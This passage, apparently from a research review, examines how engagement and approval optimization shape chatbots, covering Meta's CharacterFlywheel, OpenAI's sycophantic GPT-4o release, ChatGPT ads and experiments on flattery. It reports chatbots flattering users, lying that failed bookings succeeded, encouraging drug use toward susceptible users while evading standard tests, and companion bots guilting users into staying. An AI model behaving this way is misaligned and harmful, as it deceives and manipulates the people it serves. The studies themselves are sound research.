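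Such checks look for prohibited content, so they are poorly suited to catching harm that builds up over many conversations when each reply is harmless on its own. YouTube's staff described the same problem with videos about appearance. The report's full table of results has rows for needless refusals but none for safety violations. Its main quality metrics cover faults such as preachy tone, repetitive phrases and poor formatting, but not flattery or agreement with false beliefs. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% over the first eight versions. The team counted this as an improvement, and it may well have been one, but nobody checked how much of the added warmth was deserved.

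During engagement training, characters became much better at following their creators' instructions, with violations falling from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Some other abilities declined, and the score on one programming test fell from 86% for the original Llama model to 66.6% for version 7.

The report describes a product for "entertainment, social connections and well-being" but does not measure well-being. It does not report whether users became more or less lonely, slept worse, saw their friends less or found it hard to stop, and it includes no survey of whether they were glad of the time they had spent. Depth rose by 19.4% in the test of version 13, which could mean that the chatbot had become better company or that users had formed a stronger habit of using it.

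### Features that bring people back

Some of the gains in CharacterFlywheel came from image features. Version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, and breadth rose by 1.7% compared with text alone. In version 10, the chatbot could also send a picture unprompted when it predicted that one would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for that version's gain.

Memory and suggested follow-up questions work in a similar way. A chatbot that remembers a user's job and family is more useful, but also harder to leave for a competitor that would have to learn everything again. A suggested question can help someone who doesn't know what to ask, or it can prolong a conversation after the user has what they need. Features can also change how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that the effect was broad.

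Features then influence later training, because they change the behavior developers record. If an app adds a button with a ready-made next question, more people will continue, and a model trained on continuation will score the chatbot's preceding replies higher even though the button caused the increase. Response speed also changes how long people continue. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%, although the replies were no worse. YouTube had a comparable problem with clicks on the video at the top of a list.

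### Why a launch decision is also optimization

Suppose a company doesn't use engagement measures in training. Its engineers change the model for an ordinary reason, such as fixing mistakes in its code, and release the new version if an A/B test shows that it brings more users back.

Changing one behavior of a language model usually changes others, so the new version may also be slightly more flattering, or less willing to admit that it doesn't know something. The test doesn't measure these changes separately, so a version that brings people back passes with all of them. Over many releases, this process resembles natural selection. It also resembles a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model changes after a success and stays the same after a failure.

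AI companies rarely say which measures decide their launches. When OpenAI bought the A/B-testing company Statsig in September 2025, it said in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that Statsig's platform had "already played a central role" in how OpenAI releases products. Such a platform can count correct answers as easily as return visits, so the purchase shows that testing matters to OpenAI but doesn't show which measures it uses.

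A reward model can also be used to test chatbots. Han and colleagues checked their predictor of hearts against ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. They therefore proposed using it, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release. Hearts would then influence the chatbot even if they were never used to train it.

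#### Choosing the best of eight

A simple model shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose a version's retention depends on two traits:

retention = usefulness + flattery

A company has eight candidate versions of its chatbot and releases the one with the highest retention. Usefulness and flattery are unrelated across the versions, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.

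Because the two traits vary independently, the SD of retention is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The best of eight random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 SD above the mean, so the winner's retention is about 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.01 above average. The two traits vary equally, so each accounts for half of this on average. The winner is therefore about 1 SD more useful and 1 SD more flattering than the typical candidate. Although none of the engineers was trying to make it flatter anyone, it is more flattering than roughly 84% of the versions they might have produced.

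The company will probably be pleased, since its users got a more useful chatbot. But if it could have chosen by usefulness alone, it would have gained 1.42 SD of usefulness and no extra flattery.

In general, when the traits are unrelated:

rise in flattery = m × SD(flattery)² / SD(measured retention)

Here m is the average advantage of the best candidate, 1.42 for eight and 0.56 for two. Changing the assumptions one at a time weakens the effect:

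| Assumption | Rise in flattery, in its own SDs |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.01 |
| Two candidates instead of eight | 0.40 |
| Random error in the test as variable as the real differences in retention | 0.71 |
| More flattering versions tend to be less useful (correlation of −0.5) | 0.71 |
| Flattery varies half as much as usefulness | 0.64 |

Random error is a bigger obstacle for a small company than for Meta, whose tests on large numbers of users could often detect a change of about one percent in breadth. A company can also deliberately weaken the effect by measuring flattery and rejecting candidates with too much of it.

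Repetition strengthens this effect. Suppose the company tries eight changes in succession, each as likely to lower retention as to raise it, and keeps those that raise it. On average it keeps four, which together increase flattery by about 2.3 times the standard deviation of a single change's effect on flattery. This assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. OpenAI suspected that the changes in its GPT-4o update combined badly, though each had "looked beneficial individually" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

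Choosing which version to launch still has a weak effect compared with training. A decision to release or reject a version carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight versions carries at most three. Han and colleagues, by contrast, ran about 10,000 training steps to teach their chatbot to earn hearts. A few launch decisions can make a chatbot more flattering if its versions already differ in flattery, but they are unlikely to produce an elaborate user-retention strategy that none of the versions already had.

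The example also depends on flattery bringing people back. If flattery annoys them, the same tests will remove it. A company could find out which happens by scoring each candidate version for flattery before its A/B test and checking, over a few dozen releases, whether the more flattering versions kept more users.

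## What has commercial pressure done to ChatGPT and its rivals so far?

OpenAI had little reason to count users in its early years. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its staff judged systems such as the image generator DALL-E by whether they impressed people. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track its hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. "This was controversial at the time," said Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025. He recalled researchers asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

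By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI could compare new versions on this measure, which could affect how the chatbot behaved in a way that counting users alone would not.

### The version called HH

That month, engineers built many candidates for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on some of its users. Users preferred the replies from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return daily when they had it, according to four employees. OpenAI was choosing among candidates partly by retention, and HH, the winner, was also unusually flattering.

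The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version, HH, felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained right away. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG.

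Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be describing the same complaint, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone. The employees' account makes the decision look worse, because it means staff had identified the problem by name.

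OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and "usage patterns". Only the employees mention measuring whether users came back daily. HH won on both preference and return, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more. It is still good evidence that, in OpenAI's launch decision, what users liked and did outweighed the objections of the people whose job was to judge the chatbot's manner.

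### Why HH flattered people

OpenAI published two explanations within a week of starting the rollback. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, such as those for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the April update added another based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

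An added reward can have this effect even if nobody alters the original one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total depends on how much of it comes from thumbs:

| Share of reward from thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
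| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors honesty in the first two rows and flattery in the third, with the switch at one-third. A team that tested the thumbs reward at 20% would see nothing wrong. If a later change happened to weaken the primary reward, the team could pass that threshold without noticing.

The evidence that the training signal changed is firm, because OpenAI described the change even though doing so was against its own interest, but the evidence for a commercial motive is weaker. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, so a company that cared only about quality might have added the same reward.

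The thumbs reward also doesn't fully explain the sycophancy, because GG, the version OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had made GG flattering, and neither of OpenAI's explanations accounts for that. The company kept GG as the default because an earlier version would have lacked improvements in math, science and coding.

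OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. This was the most relevant reform, since it gave the objectors a veto. But it came late, since Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Users in crisis

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

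Cases collected by journalists cannot show how many crises ChatGPT caused, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. OpenAI's own estimate, made after August 2025, cannot show this either. It found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, so the wrong replies would affect many people, whatever first caused their problems.

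In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The company was also measuring how often people came back, and some of the people in distress came back every day for many hours. In a retention figure, they looked the same as people who found ChatGPT useful.

### From "healthy engagement" to "Code Orange"

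OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that its "goal isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. It also said it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It reasoned that people ChatGPT helps will decide to subscribe.

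OpenAI rejected time spent, the measure YouTube adopted in 2012, but kept retention. Retention is a better measure because a chatbot that answers in one message does badly on time spent but can do well on return visits. But retention can hold steady while the value of each visit falls, as happens in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences.

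GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o later that month, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October customers could choose a friendlier personality, and Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

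That same month, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The 5% target is the clearest evidence of a business goal based on engagement, and it resembles Zuckerberg's goal of a 12% increase in time spent for 2016. It doesn't show that anyone changed a reward or a launch rule to meet it, because OpenAI could also have tried to win daily users with a better app or new features. The message is troubling because Turley connected weak growth with the safer model, which gave every team working on the chatbot's personality a commercial reason to reverse some of the changes that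 had made it safer. The target doesn't contradict OpenAI's August statement, which disclaimed time spent and clicks as goals but not daily use.

### The arrival of advertising

Advertising played no part in this, because ChatGPT had no ads. Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Altman calling the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 and describing advertising as "a last resort". OpenAI was under considerable pressure to find money. DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its projected capital spending at $115 billion by 2029. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, paid for Plus or Pro.

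In January 2026, OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It said that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," the company wrote, adding that it put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote the post. She had earlier led the launch of ads in Facebook's News Feed and eventually ran the Facebook app, according to Digiday.

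OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. It kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

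#### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and safety policy at OpenAI for two years, resigned that week. In an essay for the New York Times, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that ads are not immoral and that the first version would probably follow the principles. She worried about later versions because the company was "building an economic engine" that would give it strong incentives to override its own rules. She recalled that Facebook had once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually abandoned those commitments under pressure from advertising.

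Her comparison is sound but limited, because the broken promises she cites were about privacy and governance, not about what Facebook's ranking rewarded. She also wrote that OpenAI already optimized for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. She based this on published reports and did not say she had seen it herself.

Hitzig proposed three ways to keep chatbots affordable without letting one company use the data however it likes. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labor could pay a surcharge to subsidize everyone else. A board that includes independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over how the company uses conversations for ads. Or a cooperative could hold the data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health records. OpenAI's principles differ from all three proposals in that OpenAI can change them by itself.

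#### What advertisers pay for

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI introduced a self-service tool and per-click pricing in May, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By then, most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. For outcome-based bids, advertisers report what people do on the advertiser's site after clicking, and the system learns to find users who will do the same.

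OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the sale of each ad space as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the advertiser with the highest result wins and pays just enough to keep first place. Suppose a hotel chain bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, and a tent maker bids $3 with a score of 0.8. The results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the tent maker wins and pays 2.0/0.8 = $2.50 a click.

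Pricing ads by the click gives OpenAI a different incentive from YouTube's. OpenAI gains more from conversations about things to buy than from long ones. Two quick questions about camping might earn it $2.50, while a long conversation about loneliness earns nothing if ads cannot appear beside it. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI turned to two outside companies to find more advertisers for its unused space. While space goes unsold, extra hours of chatting add little revenue. A company in this position still wants people to return often enough to ask its chatbot, rather than Google, about things to buy.

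For now, subscriptions matter far more than advertising. A billion dollars a year in ad revenue is less than a dollar for each of more than a billion weekly users, while one Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. The average understates revenue per ad viewer because it includes people who never see ads, but advertising is too small and too recent to explain how OpenAI has treated engagement since 2023.

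#### Have the principles held?

OpenAI has repeated its main promises in each announcement, and no public evidence shows that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, but the company has loosened other limits. At first, ads were mostly for things like household goods, travel and local services. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company began to allow some health and finance ads in August, its fourth change to the ad rules since March. This brings OpenAI closer to showing ads beside conversations about illness, though allowing health advertisers is not the same thing.

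In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Because a business sponsors the agent, the promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers presumably doesn't cover what the agent tells them. Letting people have a conversation with an ad is a more significant change than adding a new category of advertiser.

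In October the company explained how it selects ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and uses them to find ads that might match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks score each candidate for eligibility, relevance and engagement, while filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget.
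4. An auction decides which ad appears and what it costs.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

ChatGPT thus now has its own recommender, partly selected for engagement, underneath its answers. OpenAI runs it on different models and code from those that write the answers, which is a real safeguard against an advertiser's bid affecting a particular answer. But this separation applies while the chatbot is answering, and the HH episode concerned a decision made beforehand. If OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT and released the one whose users clicked more ads, answers could become more commercial over time even with the two systems separate. Nothing indicates that OpenAI does this, but an outsider would have trouble finding out, which is why the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust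 a model's accuracy if its maker trained it to earn advertising revenue.

### What the Model Spec promises

The closest OpenAI comes to a rule about this is in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. As of March 2026, a section called "No other objectives" committed the company to optimizing responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). This covers the training signal more directly than the advertising principles do. But OpenAI still decides which time is beneficial, the same judgment YouTube was trying to make with "valued watchtime". The time-on-site wording also doesn't cover a target for daily users.

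In October, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the passage closest to the HH problem: a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. The model should consider what a user might think after learning more or having time to reflect, without treating its guess as the user's decision. In terms of the two-selves model, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to consult the reflective self.

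Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, compared the versions line by line and thought the new one was similar in philosophy to the old. He regretted that OpenAI had cut instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, which the company had classed as style guidance.

OpenAI calls the Spec a target, and says it describes the model, not the whole product or every detail of training. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI launched HH without a test for it. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that check its models against the Spec. This makes the Spec more useful, because a failure on a published test is harder to overrule than a tester's feeling that something is off.

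### Lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company conceded that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and promised that ChatGPT would better support people in crisis. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

A family could win a wrongful-death suit without proving anything about what OpenAI optimized, because the suit is about one person's death. The suits may still produce useful evidence later. Much of what outsiders know about Meta's goals for how much time teenagers spend on its platforms came from documents that lawyers obtained for trial, and a court could also make OpenAI's test results for HH public.

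### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other companies under similar pressure have made different choices. Anthropic says it will never run ads on Claude, and it mocked ads in AI in a Super Bowl commercial shortly before ads appeared in ChatGPT. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide, Google and Microsoft put ads in their AI products, drawing on campaigns that advertisers already run with them, while the AI search company Perplexity gave up ads entirely. Google's ads extend its existing business, since they appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, which are parts of its search engine.

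Meta has been the most open about training for engagement. In its CharacterFlywheel project, the business goal, the training signal and the launch measure were all aimed at increasing engagement. At OpenAI, the evidence about business goals and launch measures comes largely from employees who spoke to reporters. The one documented change to the training signal was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company said had helped cause ChatGPT's sycophancy.

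Anthropic's pledge is the clearest restraint, but Anthropic gives up less by making it than OpenAI would. Hitzig noted that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. The pledge also removes only one of Anthropic's reasons to want users to return, since Claude's subscribers still decide each month whether to keep paying.

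## What happens when language models are optimized for approval, return visits or sales?

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the reward for thumbs-up ratings. In an experiment, researchers can change only the training signal and compare the model before and after.

### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

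Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users five months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot toward replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down, then collected new conversations with the retrained version. They stopped when the ratings stopped rising.

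The simulated users discussed bad habits with a therapy chatbot or asked for help with bookings, advice on trying something harmful such as smoking, or answers about politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, because admitting the error earned a thumbs-down.

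In that first experiment, every user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that 98 users out of 100 approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement:

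| What the chatbot does | Approvals from 98 ordinary users | Approvals from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives each group what it approves of | 98 | 2 | 100 |

If the chatbot can't tell susceptible users from the rest, honesty easily earns more reward, but if it can, it loses no reward by targeting the susceptible users, however few there are. The chatbot used cues in users' background descriptions to tell them apart, and it targeted susceptible users even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

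This kind of harm is hard to find with ordinary tests. A chatbot that behaves terribly toward 2% of users and perfectly toward the rest has an average failure rate of 2%. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently from the original model.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users would reward, so the results show what models can learn if such users exist, but not how common those users are. The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these models are still small.

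### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) optimized models to beat competing messages rather than to win approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two competing messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

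Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of bad behavior. These are the results for the second method, with gains in percentage points over an even split against the untrained model:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: gain in win rate** | | +0.5 | | +5.9 |
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections: gain in win rate** | | +3.0 | | +4.9 |
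| Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Social media: gain in win rate** | | +7.5 | | +2.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encourages unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But most of the increases were small. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

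The abstract also makes the tradeoff look clearer than it was, because two of its pairings combine results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but deception rose only 5.7% in the run with that gain. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, depending on the method, while its win rate hardly changed. That rise looks more like a side effect of the training than something the model needed to do to sell more. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help to distinguish these explanations.

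El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 18%, and populism by an average of 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. So the first two effects are fairly robust, while the others depend on the audience.

The researchers tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulation's prediction. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason. The simulated buyers also never saw the product, so they couldn't return a smartwatch case that turned out not to be silicone, as real buyers can.

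### Does flattery bring people back?

The best evidence that flattery makes people want to return to a chatbot comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers varied the replies that people received and did not train any models.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

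In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot disapproved. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it about 13% higher. In another of the experiments, a friendlier tone made no significant difference to these judgments, so making a chatbot less friendly probably wouldn't help much.

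The main difficulty is that the study had no neutral group, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledged, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. A chatbot that disapproves of you might make you doubt yourself, so the gap between the groups might partly reflect the effect of disapproval. The study also measured return only as an intention that participants stated after a single conversation.

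*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering version of GPT-4o did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with a neutral version did. The experiment didn't ask people how right they felt or whether they would apologize, so it isn't a direct replication, but it is a reason to suspect that disapproval accounts for part of the earlier result.

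The same team ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group became more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot relative to friends and family, narrowing the gap between the two by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70.

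They did not spend less time with other people, become less intellectually humble or feel worse in general. The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where validation might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary use.

When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% of them most wanted to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to get rid of flattery.

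### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how chatbots on six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai, responded to 1,200 goodbyes. In 37% of cases, the chatbot answered with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had more to tell them. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations.

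The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell, though the baseline was probably very small, since most people who say goodbye then leave. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

The appeals also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticize it to others. A company that measured only the length of conversations would keep the appeals, while one that measured retention over several months might drop them.

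The audit doesn't show where the appeals came from. The companies might have trained for longer conversations or written clingy characters, or the models might have picked up the behavior from fiction. Training for engagement doesn't always produce such appeals. A chatbot that Meta trained to earn heart emojis started saying goodbye too often.

### Does the appeal last?

Most feedback used in training comes from a single reply or conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of repeated conversations over a month. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that made it more relationship-seeking, meaning that it joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might. They added or subtracted this pattern to set the behavior at five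 levels, from cold to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one level for short conversations every weekday.

On the first day, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. But people with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their interest in AI companionship rose by about 6 points. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and the researchers estimated that warmth added one such person for every 23 who used a warm version. Some people would fall into this group by chance, because the researchers fitted each person's trends to a few ratings.

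After four weeks, the warm and cold versions produced no detectable difference in loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. The trial was large, so it is good evidence against big effects on the average person over a month. It is much less informative about people who are in crisis or who chat for hours a day.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5 on a scale where 0 was the unmodified model and 1 was the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 and found that models had been getting warmer since 2023. You would expect this trend if developers had been optimizing for short-term ratings, though other changes in training could also have caused it.

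### Why did the heaviest users have the worst outcomes?

The most frequently cited evidence of harm comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, and reported more compulsive use.

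People chose how much time to spend, though, and whatever made them choose more might also have made them lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that removes only part of this problem.

Suppose that the chatbot has no effect on its users, and that 100 people all start at 2.2 on the study's four-point loneliness scale and chat for five minutes a day. In the second week, ten of them go through a breakup. Their loneliness rises to 3.0 and they start chatting for 15 minutes a day. At the end of the month, the heaviest users are 0.8 points lonelier than everyone else. The chatbot looks harmful, even after adjusting for initial loneliness, because everyone started at the same level.

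Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but this doesn't show a benefit either. Every participant had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the change.

The randomized part of the trial is more useful for judging engagement. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, 11% longer than people with the neutral voice, and their outcomes were about as good. Both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group after adjustment for time spent, but that adjustment is questionable because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, the more engaging voice caused no obvious harm in a month of light use.

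In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated tools to analyze more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Conversations with emotional content were concentrated among a small number of users. The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more likely than others to call it a friend, though few people in either group did. Respondents volunteered through a pop-up, and the survey can't show whether heavy use came before or after the attachment.

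*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, has the same difficulty. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but only 439 people answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use the app rather than being assigned to it.

### What happens when people stop?

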